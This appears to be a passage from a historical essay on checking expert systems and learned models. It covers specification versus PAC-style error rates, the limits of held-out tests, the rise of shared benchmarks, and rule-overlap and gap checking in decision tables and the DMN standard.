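A program meets its specification if, for every permitted input x, a required property P holds for x and the program's output f(x). For example, the bank might require that its program never approve a loan to anyone under 18. If the program approves a loan to even one 17-year-old, it fails the specification, even if it has handled a million other applications correctly.

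The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), defined success in learning as a matter of probability. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the modern form of the definition. Some rule f, unknown to the learner, gives the right label for every case. Cases arrive at random from a distribution D, also unknown. From a sample of labelled cases, the learner produces a model h. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model must satisfy

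Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε,

where x is a new case drawn from D. The number ε is the largest acceptable error rate, and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it because the training sample happened to be unrepresentative. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, there must be at least a 95 percent chance that training produces a model that errs on no more than 1 percent of new cases. The definition allows some error because, as Servedio explains, a learner might have to see every possible case to rule out very rare exceptions.

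| | Specification | Generalization |
|---|---|---|
| What must hold | Every permitted input gets an output with the stated property | A new case gets the wrong output with probability at most ε |
| Effect of one wrong output | The system is incorrect | None, if errors are rare enough |
| Weight of a rare case | The same as a common one | In proportion to how often it occurs |
| What a developer needs for a check | A written property | Labelled cases from the conditions of use |
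| If the mix of cases changes | The result still holds | The error rate may rise |

Valiant's original definition was stricter. The learned program could wrongly answer "no" in a small share of cases, but could never wrongly answer "yes". One of his algorithms achieves this by deleting conditions from a rule that starts with too many. Suppose the bank's true policy is to approve anyone who meets certain conditions, all of which are on a list of 20 candidates, such as having a steady job or owning a home. The algorithm starts with a rule that requires all 20 and then processes examples of applicants who deserve approval. If one of them does not own a home, home ownership cannot be part of the policy, so the algorithm deletes it. It never deletes a true condition, because every applicant who deserves approval meets all the true conditions. The rule is therefore always at least as strict as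 the true policy, so it never approves an applicant who should be refused.

Valiant also calculated how many examples are enough. A learner that may have to delete up to S conditions needs at most 2h(S + ln h) examples to have a probability of at least 1 − 1/h of refusing no more than 1/h of deserving applicants. For S = 20 and h = 100, that is 200 × (20 + 4.6), or about 4,920 examples. With 99 percent probability, the bank's rule then refuses no more than 1 in 100 of the applicants it should approve. The rule also approves nobody it should refuse, and this guarantee covers every possible applicant, as a specification does. Both guarantees assume that the true policy is a combination of the 20 conditions. For other problems Valiant allowed errors in both directions, and the modern definition treats both kinds alike.

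These algorithms learned logical expressions, which a rule checker could have read. Valiant defended using such expressions partly by pointing out that the most famous expert systems, including MYCIN, used essentially nothing more powerful.

Valiant and the builders of rule checkers dealt differently with impossible and rare inputs. The ONCOCIN checker's tables included impossible cases such as pregnant males, and an expert had to confirm that these needed no rule. Valiant's definition requires no such check, because an impossible input has probability zero and cannot add to the error. He considered a program's behaviour on "unnatural" inputs irrelevant. However, a probability distribution also gives very little weight to inputs that are possible but rare, such as a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses, whereas that patient stays in the checker's table after an expert rules out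 pregnant males.

### What a test can show

A held-out test estimates a model's error rate, and an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 shows how accurate the estimate is. If a developer tests a model on n independent cases, the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true one by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). Setting this to 0.05 gives

t = √(ln 40 / 2n).

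For n = 10,000, t = √(3.689 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If a model gets 3 percent of 10,000 test cases wrong, the developer can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is between about 1.6 and 4.4 percent. The formula doesn't depend on how the model works, so it applies equally to a neural network and a rule base. The developer needs the correct label for each test case but no other specification.

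The estimate is valid only for cases from the same distribution as the test cases. Menzies and Pecheur give the example of a decision tree that two researchers built to predict software development effort. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with actual effort in the training data, but less than 0.25 in data from another project. Some of that drop would probably have appeared on new cases from the original source too, since models usually do best on their own training data.

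Rare faults are a more serious limitation. If a fault affects one case in 10,000, the probability that a test of 1,000 cases contains no example of it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. For a test of 10,000 cases, the probability is still about 37 percent, and a developer would need about 30,000 cases for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once. An example that did appear would be easy to overlook, because a model that is wrong 3 percent of the time would make roughly 300 errors in a test of 10,000 cases, and the fault might account for only one of them.

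A rule checker can find a conflict between two of the bank's rules without any test cases. It compares the rules' conditions, so it can find the conflict whether one applicant in ten meets both sets of conditions or one in a million does. But it will never find a rule that gives bad advice to one applicant in ten and contradicts no other rule. A test of 100 cases would almost certainly include some of those applicants, since the probability of missing them all is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or less than 3 in 100,000.

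Experiments with seeded faults, errors that researchers put into a system on purpose, suggest that the two approaches find different errors. Preece and two colleagues at the University of Savoie seeded three versions of a 207-rule system that diagnosed aerospace faults. In each version, a program that looked for conflicts and redundancy found at least 35 percent of the seeded faults, one that looked for missing rules found at least 27 percent, and test cases generated by a third revealed at least 27 percent. Together the three methods found at least 61 percent, and fewer than 29 percent of the detected faults were found by more than one method. Three versions are too few for statistical confidence, as Preece acknowledges.

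An earlier experiment at the University of Minnesota was less favourable to rule checking. A simple checker found 19 to 38 percent of the seeded faults, depending on the development stage at which the researchers had introduced them. Test cases chosen from the system's functional requirements found 62 to 92 percent. But the checker could only compare pairs of rules, and the system had 41 rules, few enough for exhaustive testing.

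### What the four anomalies become in a learned classifier

A classifier that returns one label for each input cannot both approve and refuse the same applicant, so it cannot contain a conflict in the original sense, but its training data can still contain the disagreement behind one. If the bank trains a model on the decisions of two loan officers who disagree about people who have recently moved house twice, the model will tend to follow whichever officer decided more of these cases. A rule checker would have reported the disagreement to someone who could settle it, but no one notices it when the model is trained. A model with several outputs can also contain true conflicts. For example, if it predicts sex and pregnancy separately, it could label the same person both male and pregnant.

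Most classifiers have no equivalent of circularity. A decision tree or an ordinary neural network goes from input to output in a limited number of steps and cannot return to an earlier one.

Redundancy is common in neural networks, since engineers can often remove many of the weights with little effect on the output. It does less harm there than in a rule base, where a maintainer can change one copy of a rule and forget the other, because nobody maintains a neural network by editing individual weights. Duplicated training data is a closer counterpart to the double counting that could affect MYCIN, since a duplicated case normally counts twice in training.

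A missing rule resembles an input unlike anything in the training data, but a rule base gives no answer in that situation, while a classifier gives one anyway. Menzies and Pecheur therefore recommend putting a detector in front of the model to catch unfamiliar inputs. In their example, a program learned a boundary around familiar data from a flight simulator. Most of the data from one kind of aircraft failure fell inside the boundary, so a controller trained on the familiar data could be expected to cope. Much of the data from another kind of failure fell well outside, and in such a case the system might hand control to the pilot.

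Such a detector does only part of the rule checker's job. The ONCOCIN checker listed missing rules before any patient arrived, so the team had time to write them, whereas the detector reacts only after an unfamiliar input appears. The detector also measures how similar an input is to the training data, which is an imperfect guide to whether the model can handle it, because a model may be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one.

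### The argument that the old methods could not transfer

These differences suggest an argument that machine learning engineers had no use for the old methods:

1. The old methods compared a system with its specification or looked for faults in the form of its rules.
2. A learned model has no rules that a checker can read.
3. A learned model has no specification, because developers turn to learning when nobody can write down what the right outputs are.
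4. What matters in a learned model is its error rate on new cases, which a held-out test measures directly.
5. The old methods therefore had nothing to contribute.

Each of the first four statements is true of some methods or some models, but the conclusion needs them to be true of all.

Besides comparisons with a specification and searches for faulty rules, the old methods included tests that used only a system's outputs, such as the blind ratings of MYCIN's answers and the scenarios in the nuclear guidelines. These tests would have worked on a neural network because they didn't require inspecting rules.

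Some learned models have rules that a checker can read. Menzies and Pecheur show a decision tree, built from 506 examples of Boston housing, that they call "virtually unreadable by a human". A rule checker could have read it without difficulty. They also point out that a small change in the training data can produce a very different tree. An expert's reading would therefore be out of date each time developers retrained the model, but the developers could rerun an automatic checker.

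### Whether expert systems had specifications

The argument's strongest claim is that learned models have no specification. Kästner et al. (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, call the lack of specifications a key difference between machine learning and traditional software engineering. Valiant had used tables as an example of objects that people learn to recognize, often without being able to explain how. Nobody can write down a property that all photographs of tables have and no other photographs do.

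However, the comparison here should be with expert systems, not traditional software, because the old methods were for expert systems, and these seldom had full specifications either. *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation* (Lydiard, 1992) attributes most of the problems specific to checking knowledge-based systems to the lack of a clear specification. The experts' work could involve judgements that nobody had made explicit, which is similar to Valiant's point about tables. *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* (Tsai, Vishnuvajjala and Zhang, 1997) summarizes surveys in which 43 percent of systems used prototypes as their requirements. A program that serves as its own specification meets it automatically, so comparing the two cannot reveal any errors.

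Developers of expert systems therefore often relied on error rates too. Gilstrap wrote that whether a system was accepted usually depended on the percentage of test cases it passed. He thought requiring 100 percent was unreasonable because human experts did not achieve it. Lydiard recommended aiming for adequacy rather than correctness, which might involve estimating how often a system made mistakes and what each one cost. Multiplying these two figures gives the expected loss, which developers of learned models commonly try to minimize.

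They also had a way to use partial specifications. Preece describes a recommendation, which he credits to a 1990 paper by John Rushby, to divide requirements into minimum and desired ones. Minimum requirements often rule out certain behavior, such as proposing dangerously unbalanced loads in Preece's vehicle-loading example. Desired requirements describe how good the solutions should be, for example that at least 90 percent of the proposed loads come within 15 percent of the best possible. The ban on unbalanced loads is a specification in the strict sense because it covers every permitted input. The 90 percent target is a success rate, which a developer can estimate from a sample of cases, as for a learned model. Expert-system researchers were therefore already using both notions of correctness for a single program.

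Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) also identified two kinds of formal specification for an expert system's answers, each suited to different classes of system. In constraint satisfaction, an answer must meet a set of stated conditions, as a computer configuration must. In model inversion, the program reasons backward through a model, for example from a device's symptoms to the fault that would cause them. Neither kind requires the program to contain rules, so either could apply to a learned model that did the same job.

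### Partial specifications for learned models

For the pneumonia model, a doctor could have specified that asthma must never lower a patient's predicted risk. An engineer can test this without knowing which patients died, by adding asthma to a patient's record, changing nothing else, and checking whether the predicted risk falls. A neural network that had learned the misleading pattern could fail this test even though it passed a test on held-out data.

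Testing thousands of records this way does not prove that the property holds for all possible patients, and engineers developed methods for proving such properties of large neural networks only later. Someone also has to think of testing for asthma, and a network may have learned other harmful patterns that nobody has thought to test for, as the original team feared.

Writing requirements for learned models remains difficult. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a conference paper, still describes a need for a systematic process for modelling and reasoning about such requirements, and proposes a framework to provide one. Kästner et al. consider the problem less new than it looks, because software engineers routinely work with what they call "iffy specifications".

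Partial specifications are worth writing because models with the same error rate can differ in important ways. Suppose one loan model wrongly refuses 1 percent of all applicants at random, while another wrongly refuses everyone from a town that supplies 1 percent of applicants. The second model would violate a requirement that an applicant's town must never change the decision, and an engineer could test for this by changing the town in each application.

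### How much of the break this explains

Machine learning's different notion of correctness is a good reason why nobody ran a conflict or circularity checker on a neural network, but it doesn't justify neglecting the methods that judged a system by its outputs.

In the 1990s many of the learned systems in industrial use were still decision trees or sets of rules, so the technical obstacle cannot explain why machine-learning practitioners used the checkers so little in those years.

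The change in what counted as success may have done more to discourage researchers from using the older methods. Suppose an engineer spends several days finding and correcting a conflict that affects one case in 10,000. Someone responsible for a specification would see this as repairing an incorrect program, while someone who judges a model by its error rate would see an improvement of at most a hundredth of a percentage point, far too little for a test of 10,000 cases to measure reliably. A researcher who knew the older methods would work could still reasonably decide not to use them.

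There is little evidence that researchers reasoned this way. Menzies and Pecheur, who knew the rule-checking literature, come closest. For systems that learn, they recommended examining performance on unseen data, how accuracy improves with more data, detection of unfamiliar inputs, whether repeated training gives similar models, and whether people can read the result. They left out checks for conflicts and redundancy, but did not explain why. Not everyone in machine learning thought a low error rate was enough. Langley and Simon also wanted an expert to read the learned rules.

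## How shared test sets became machine learning's measure of quality

From the late 1980s, machine learning researchers increasingly judged their methods by benchmarks, which are shared tasks with a fixed test set and a score for comparing systems. Researchers who compete on a score have little reason to do work that doesn't raise it. This might explain why they made so little use of verification and validation, whatever the technical merits of those methods.

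### Two communities at one conference

In 1987 expert-system developers and machine learning researchers still went to the same conference. AAAI-87 drew more than 6,700 people to Seattle, where Soloway and colleagues presented their paper on XCON's maintenance. *A Review of Machine Learning at AAAI-87* (Greiner, Silver and colleagues, 1988) covered ten papers on machine learning and three on knowledge acquisition, the work of getting knowledge into an expert system.

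Research on expert systems and machine learning overlapped. McDermott, who had created XCON, wrote a paper with three others on KNACK, a program that questioned an expert, built an expert system from the answers and looked for gaps in its knowledge. Weiss, Galen and Tadepalli described a program that used a medical database of about 3,000 cases to derive diagnostic rules as good as those of human experts. A rule checker could have examined the output of either program.

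Greiner and colleagues noticed that machine learning researchers were becoming "increasingly concerned about validating claims", and thought the experiments that compared several systems on the same training data were particularly significant. But "validating" meant something different here than it did for O'Keefe and O'Leary. Expert-system developers validated a program for the people who would use it, whereas machine learning researchers validated a claim about a method, such as that it needed fewer examples than other methods, and the trained program mattered only as evidence.

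One result from the conference shows how much a score can depend on the data. Fisher's program COBWEB, which groups similar cases together, diagnosed a set of soybean diseases perfectly after ten training cases. Fisher attributed this speed to the unusually close correlation between symptoms and diseases in that dataset. Another program might have done as well on the same data, and COBWEB might have done much worse on a harder dataset.

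The communities were already separating. Machine learning now had its own conference. A paper could not appear both there and at a general AI conference, so researchers had to choose an audience.

### The call for experiments

In *Research Papers in Machine Learning*, Langley (1987) told contributors to the journal *Machine Learning* that evaluation was central to any paper. They could evaluate an algorithm by testing it, proving theorems about it, or comparing its behaviour with human learning. Langley also warned that too much standardization could make a young discipline rigid.

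A second editorial, Langley's *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science* (1988), concentrated on the first of these options. Langley recommended measuring performance on a separate, randomly chosen test set and comparing the result with that of a very simple method. A learner that scores 91 percent is unimpressive if a method that always names the most common class scores 90. He noted that few researchers had compared different learning methods on the same tasks, and expected more to do so once "standard databases" became available. Later that year he and Dennis Kibler expanded the editorial into a workshop paper.

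In 1987 David Aha and graduate students at Langley's university, the University of California, Irvine, set up an online archive of datasets that became known as the UCI repository. Most of the datasets contained only a few hundred or a few thousand cases, so a researcher could test a new algorithm on many of them with an ordinary computer. Comparisons between algorithms soon became common, according to Drummond and Japkowicz's *Warning*, which sets out two opposing views of the practice. By the time they wrote it, publishing a machine learning paper without performance tests was "unthinkable".

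Langley had wanted experiments that explained why a method worked. He suggested removing one component of a program at a time to see whether performance fell, and adding controlled amounts of noise to artificial data. Real datasets were less useful for this because researchers could not change one characteristic and leave the rest alone. But a simpler experiment became the most common, in which researchers trained two algorithms on several UCI datasets and declared the winner to be whichever did significantly better on more of them. By 2000 Langley was urging authors to go beyond such "bake-offs".

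### DARPA's speech contests

DARPA turned to benchmarks because it could not tell whether its grants were producing anything, according to Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), which draws on archives and interviews with 45 people from across the history of AI research. For decades DARPA had given leading researchers large grants with few conditions. In the 1980s some of its program managers lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they relied on how nervous the speakers seemed and how other grant holders reacted. Language research was judged in a similar way. Senior academics interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) recalled small demonstrations that were judged only by whether the audience had ever seen a machine do such a thing.

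In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA program manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition. Teams would build programs to transcribe speech, and DARPA would score the programs on recordings the teams had not heard. The most accurate team would win the grant, but every team had to share its methods. One researcher complained that the competition was "like being in first grade again".

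Charles Wayne, another program manager, organized the first contest in 1987. A rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University competed against a statistical model from the company BBN. The statistical model was based on estimates, made from recordings, of how likely sounds and words were to follow one another. It won narrowly. DARPA invited five more teams the following year, and the statistical approach won decisively.

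These contests damaged the case for handwritten rules more directly than any criticism of their maintenance did. Rule checking would probably not have changed the outcome. It could have removed contradictions from the Carnegie Mellon system, but Koch and Peterson attribute the statistical model's advantage to its handling of ambiguity in real speech, and even consistent rules may handle that badly.

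DARPA later ran common tasks in machine translation, fingerprint recognition and other subjects. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) credit the programme with encouraging the shift from symbolic AI, which includes expert systems, to machine learning. But DARPA also supported verification by funding work on EVA, Lockheed's rule checker.

### Why comparison became cheap

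Freiesleben and Zezulka divide a benchmark into four parts. MNIST, which researchers at Bell Labs introduced in the early 1990s, has all of them:

- The learning problem is to identify a handwritten digit from a small grey image.
- The dataset consists of labelled images, divided into a training set and a test set.
- The metric is the proportion of test images a model gets right.
- The public leaderboard ranks models by that proportion.

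For a test set of n cases, a model's measured error is

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to case i, yᵢ is the recorded answer, and ℓ is the penalty for a difference between them. When the metric is accuracy, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Once people have labelled the cases, a computer can do this sum for any number of models at almost no cost.

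Expert-system developers had no comparable benchmark. MYCIN's eight evaluators rated 100 results by hand, and a team with a new program would have had to persuade them, or similar experts, to rate its results too. If the panel changed, the two programs' ratings would also have reflected different people's opinions. With a benchmark, a student could compare a new method with the best existing ones without an expert's help.

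Shared test sets made results easy to compare, which suited a field that advanced in small steps. Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked at Bell Labs, observed that error rates on shared tasks usually fell by a fixed percentage each year until they levelled off, mostly through many small improvements. An error rate of 30 percent that falls by a tenth each year drops to about 10.5 percent in ten years. Researchers who relied on demonstrations would probably have missed most of these improvements.

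Machine learning succeeded largely in fields that used common tasks systematically. This is good evidence that the tasks helped, but the conditions they require also explain part of the correlation. A common task needs plentiful examples and answers that are easy to score, and learning algorithms do best under the same conditions.

### ImageNet and the narrowing of research

The most famous benchmark result came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with the objects they show, which had about 1.3 million images by 2012. That year, a neural network called AlexNet beat every other entry in ImageNet's annual competition by more than ten percentage points. AlexNet's design was close to that of a network from 1989, and the main difference was size. AlexNet had 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which its developers trained using graphics processors, while the older network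 had about 10,000.

In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and says it took striking results on a benchmark people understood to start changing minds. Specialists in checking expert systems never had such a result to show. A doubter could read that COVER had found faults at Bell Canada, but no public ranking showed that systems checked with COVER gave better advice.

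Koch and Peterson argue that the same practice later narrowed the field. They estimated publication rates for several approaches using 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018. Work on deep learning grew rapidly from 2013, while work on the alternatives stagnated. When a paper's importance depends on beating the best score, a researcher's safest choice is to improve the current best method slightly. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI evaluation, repeats this argument and adds that benchmarks suited deep learning because developers could reliably raise its scores by making the models larger.

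Benchmarks did not have this effect by themselves, and for about 25 years they coexisted with models that an expert or a rule checker could read. Koch and Peterson describe the 1990s and 2000s as a varied period, in which decision trees, neural networks and several statistical methods all had supporters. Papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so readers could credit a method for learning from little data. The field narrowed only after large datasets and fast processors gave one approach a lasting lead.

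### Whether benchmarks displaced verification and validation

Suppose two teams enter loan models in a public competition. A model that scores 91.2 percent beats one that scores 91.0 percent, even if the second model's developers have proved that it never approves an applicant under 18. Correcting a fault that affects one applicant in 10,000 would barely change either score. Making a model easier to update would not raise its score, because the test data never change. XCON's maintainers, who revised half their rules every year, could have made that work much easier without improving such a score.

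The best historical evidence that scores changed what researchers valued is the decline of interest in readable models. Early machine learning researchers considered it very important that people could understand a classifier. Drummond and Japkowicz report that this interest faded, and one side of their debate partly blames the lack of any way to measure understanding. The change affected validation directly, because the pneumonia researchers had found the asthma rule by reading a model.

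But the preference for performance came before benchmarks dominated the field. In a 1988 editorial, Langley wrote that the understandability of what a program learned was relevant only if its performance also improved. He also said that comparative studies were rare. His 1987 list of ways to evaluate a learning method was broader, but it did not include checking a system against its users' requirements. Langley was advising people who studied learning algorithms, few of whom had users. These researchers had never adopted the practice of checking systems against users' requirements, so benchmarks could not have displaced it among them.

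The dates also suggest that displacement by machine learning was not the original cause of the break. Many of the researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* remembered benchmarks becoming prominent in language research in the late 1990s and early 2000s. By then the workshops on checking expert systems had shrunk, and the last published EUROVAV proceedings date from 1999. Comparisons on UCI data began earlier, but banks and steel mills were still using readable rules in 1995.

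Benchmarks also gave researchers a common basis for comparison, which expert-system testing had lacked. Developers had compared their programs with different experts on different cases, and the few experiments on rule checkers had used different systems and different seeded faults. A common verification task was technically possible. Someone could have published a rule base with hidden faults, invited teams to find them, and ranked the checkers by faults found and false alarms. Such a contest might have shown whether EVA's theorem proving was worth the effort.

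Benchmark organizers could have scored models on whether they met requirements, rather than on average accuracy alone. For example, a competition could disqualify any loan model that approved a 17-year-old in the test set. This would not prove that a model met the requirement for every possible applicant, but it would give competitors a reason to care about it. The choice of metrics, rather than the use of shared test sets, led people to neglect requirements.

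Benchmark culture therefore better explains why the break lasted than why it happened. A researcher in 2015 who rediscovered the case for written requirements would have struggled to publish work that met them but scored lower on benchmarks.

### The return of the validation question

A system can score well on a test and still be the wrong one for its users. Netflix paid $1 million to the team that best predicted its customers' film choices, but it never used the winning algorithm. Test scores were a better guide to usefulness in protein structure prediction. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared in a Nobel Prize in 2024 for models that far outperformed earlier methods in CASP, a long-running competition. Competitors in CASP predict structures that biologists want to know, so a method that does well there is likely to be useful.

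Freiesleben and Zezulka ask what else must be true before a score supports a conclusion. The most modest conclusion is that a model will err about as often on new cases from the same source. This requires only a large enough sample of independent test cases that were not used to build the model. The claim that ImageNet scores show progress in image classification generally also requires that success on ImageNet carries over to other image collections, and that the task represents what people mean by image classification.

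Even the modest conclusion is less secure when test sets are public, as most have been since DARPA, which kept its test data hidden. The book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* notes that statisticians had recommended keeping test sets locked in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet. If thousands of researchers adjust their methods after seeing scores on the same cases, those cases are no longer strictly new. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that such reuse does not always invalidate a result, though supporting the same conclusion may require far more test cases.

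Rankings can also change with the choice of test. *Position* (2026) argues that machine learning should value ideas over small gains on leaderboards. It cites research on a "benchmark lottery", in which the winning method often depends more on the test set than on the methods' merits, and adds that random variation between training runs can exceed the improvement a paper reports. In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang object that test sets often come from arbitrary processes and that they fail to cover the full range of the task.

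These problems are easier to see on a saturated benchmark, where the best scores are close to the maximum. The best methods now classify about 99.87 percent of MNIST's 10,000 test images correctly. That leaves about 13 errors, so a rival that gets two more right has demonstrated very little. MNIST scores have also never measured whether a model can read digits on crumpled cheques, which a bank would need to know.

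More test cases do not solve this problem. MMLU, for example, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, technology executives now tell shareholders how their companies' models scored on it. If the questions were a random sample, chance would be unlikely to shift a score by much more than one percentage point. But shareholders want to know whether customers will find a model useful, not how it would do on more multiple-choice questions. The score is evidence of usefulness only if models that answer such questions well also tend to do customers' work well.

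Freiesleben and Zezulka propose a procedure adapted from psychological testing, where researchers have long had to justify what they infer from a test. An evaluator states the intended conclusion, lists the conditions under which it would follow from the score, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. On this view, a score can be valid for one use and invalid for another. O'Keefe and O'Leary made the same point about expert systems in 1993. The first step resembles Gilstrap's request that NASA's developers write down what a system was for before anyone decided whether it had passed.

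## Rule checking in decision tables, business rules and ontologies

Banks, insurers and government offices went on writing rules by hand while machine learning researchers competed on benchmarks. These organizations rarely called their rules expert systems, preferring names such as decision tables and business rules. Contradictions and gaps in the rules still caused problems, so some researchers and software companies kept working on ways to find them.

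### Decision tables and PROLOGA

A decision table arranges related rules in a grid, with one rule in each row or column. Programmers were already using such tables in the 1960s. The regular layout makes missing combinations of conditions easy to find, and the ONCOCIN checker built temporary decision tables to examine rules written in another form.

Cragun and Steudel (1987) based a checker on decision tables in *A decision-table-based processor*, which cited both the ONCOCIN program and Lockheed's CHECK. Jan Vanthienen of the Catholic University of Leuven wanted knowledge engineers to write their rules as tables from the start. His tool, PROLOGA, allows only "single-hit" tables, in which each combination of conditions falls into exactly one column. Such a table cannot contain conflicting rules, and an empty column shows that a rule is missing.

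In *Quality by Design*, an article for business readers, Vanthienen gives the example of a company with one rule to check a customer's credit if an order exceeds $1,000 and another not to check it if the order exceeds $1,000 and someone has authorized a waiver. Both rules look reasonable in a list, but they conflict when a large order has a waiver. A single-hit table has only one column for that case, so whoever fills it in has to choose whether to check credit. Another pair of rules, one for orders above $1,000 and one for orders below $500, leaves an $800 order undecided. Vanthienen adds that a complete and consistent table can still be wrong, for instance if the rule book omits an extra day's holiday that management wants to give for ten years' service.

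Faults can also arise between tables that are individually sound. *A Tool-Supported Approach to Inter-Tabular Verification* (Vanthienen, Mues and colleagues, 1997) gives an example of two tables for treating tooth decay. One prescribes removing the nerve if the decay has reached the dentine and the pain is spontaneous, but the other rules out removal whenever the decay has reached the dentine. PROLOGA can check for such conflicts quickly, by comparing pairs of columns, or completely, by following chains of tables much as KB-Reducer followed chains of rules.

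Vanthienen and colleagues ran both the quick and the complete checks on two bodies of Belgian law. The quick check took about 45 seconds on the 45 tables of disability benefit rules and 15 minutes on the 61 tables of environmental rules. The complete checks took several hours. Some of the quick check's reports were false alarms, because the tables involved never applied to the same case. Even before these checks existed, analysing the proposed disability law as tables had exposed a considerable number of ambiguities in time to remove them before the bill was published, though the researchers don't give the number.

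Their classification of faults starts from Preece and Shinghal's, and they also cite the ONCOCIN checker and Cragun and Steudel. Researchers in this line of work still knew the expert-system literature.

### Hit policies in the DMN standard

Vanthienen's university later helped write Decision Model and Notation (DMN), an industry standard. The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that sets software standards, adopted the first version of DMN in September 2015. OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (2024) lists the university as a contributor, along with IBM and the credit-scoring company FICO.

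DMN allows several rules in a table to match the same input, and the table's author declares a hit policy that determines what happens when they do. Suppose a bank's table has two rules. Rule A approves loans of up to $1,000 for applicants with a credit score of 600 or more. Rule B refers loans of $1,000 or more to a manager if the score is below 700. An applicant with a score of 650 asks for exactly $1,000, so both rules match. *Tackling the DMN Challenges with cDMN* (2020) describes the main policies, which would treat this applicant as follows.

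| Hit policy | Meaning | Result for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | Rules may not overlap | The table is faulty |
| Any | Rules may overlap if their outputs agree | The table is faulty, because the outputs differ |
| First | The first matching rule decides | Approved, if Rule A comes first |
| Collect | The output is a list of all the results | Both "approve" and "refer to a manager" |

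The hit policy records how the engine treats overlapping rules. COVER had lacked this information in the Bell Canada case. Preece and colleagues thought a checker should report such overlaps even when they were deliberate, since a different inference engine might use a different order. In a DMN table marked "First", the order is set by the table rather than left to the engine.

A first-hit table can still be hard to read. In a task description for Drools, an open-source rule engine, Red Hat repeats the standard's caution that such tables are not good practice because the meaning of a rule depends on its position. A rule may also never apply if an earlier one covers every case it was meant for.

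### Rules as boxes

Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues (2016), in *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables*, find overlaps and gaps by treating each rule as a box in space. If a table has two input columns, each rule is a rectangle on a graph, here with loan amounts along one axis and scores along the other. Rules overlap where their rectangles do, and a rule is missing wherever there is no rectangle. A table with seven input columns needs seven dimensions, but the procedure is the same:

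1. Take the first column and sort the values at which any rule begins or ends.
2. Move through these values in order, keeping a list of the rules that apply at each point.
3. For the rules on the list, repeat the process in the next column.
4. In the last column, report any rules that are still on the list together as overlapping, and any stretch with no rule as a gap.

For the bank's two rules, with scores running from 300 to 850, the results are:

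| Loan amount | Rules on the list | Scores covered | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | A | 600 to 850 | No rule for scores of 300 to 599 |
| Exactly $1,000 | A and B | 300 to 850 | Rules overlap for scores of 600 to 699 |
| Over $1,000 | B | 300 to 699 | No rule for scores of 700 to 850 |

Limiting Rule A to loans under $1,000 would remove the overlap but enlarge the second gap, because Rule A is the only rule that covers applicants with scores of 700 or more who want exactly $1,000. Limiting Rule B to loans over $1,000 would enlarge the first gap in the same way. An engineer therefore has to run the check again after each repair. The second gap, which leaves the best applicants for large loans without an answer, is probably the worse mistake, but the algorithm cannot detect this.

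Control systems can have such gaps too. Ligęza, who had proposed at the Oslo symposium that engineers treat rules as tables, describes a system whose designers specified no action for certain combinations of wheel speed and weight. He suggests that a completeness check might have revealed this.

Earlier methods could find overlaps and gaps only after someone had split the number ranges into pieces that did not overlap. For example, 151–300 and 200–250 had to become three ranges. With many columns, this could make a table exponentially larger. Calvanese and colleagues avoid this step by working directly with the endpoints of the ranges.

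The researchers used machine learning to produce large tables for testing the algorithm. They trained decision trees on 235,629 loans from the lending company LendingClub and turned each path through a tree into a rule. The paths of a tree never overlap or leave gaps, so they added faults by widening or narrowing one condition in 10 percent of the rules. In a table with 1,496 rules and seven columns, the program took about 31 seconds to find the overlaps and 18 seconds to find the gaps. The experiment shows that a rule checker can process learned rules quickly, although the trees were used only as a convenient source of tables.

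The program also produced far fewer reports than a method designed to imitate Signavio, a commercial editor. For the same table, the program listed 371 groups of overlapping rules, while the imitation listed 62,217 overlaps, reporting every pair within a group separately and often more than once. Preece had ordered COVER's checks partly to avoid overwhelming engineers with repeated reports. Calvanese and colleagues did not test whether people repaired tables faster with the shorter list.

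Their bibliography includes two of Vanthienen's papers, including one on verifying and validating knowledge-based systems, but omits the ONCOCIN checker and work by Cragun and Steudel or by Preece. A reader could still trace the idea back to 1982 in two steps. This looks more like Merton's obliteration by incorporation than forgetting.

Later researchers returned to faults that involve several tables. In an example from *Semantic DMN* (2018), one table decides whether a ship may enter a port and another decides where it refuels. A rule in the second table can never apply, because the first table refuses entry to every ship that meets the rule's other conditions. PROLOGA had checked for the same fault in 1997. *Automating Execution and Verification of BPMN+DMN Business Processes* (2025) translates tables into logical formulas so that a tool can verify them as part of a larger business process.

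### Business rules and their owners

A business rule engine does the job of an expert system's inference engine, applying company policies on discounts, insurance premiums and similar matters. The rule engine Drools matches rules to data with a descendant of the algorithm that Charles Forgy devised for the OPS languages, one of which Digital used for its expert system XCON.

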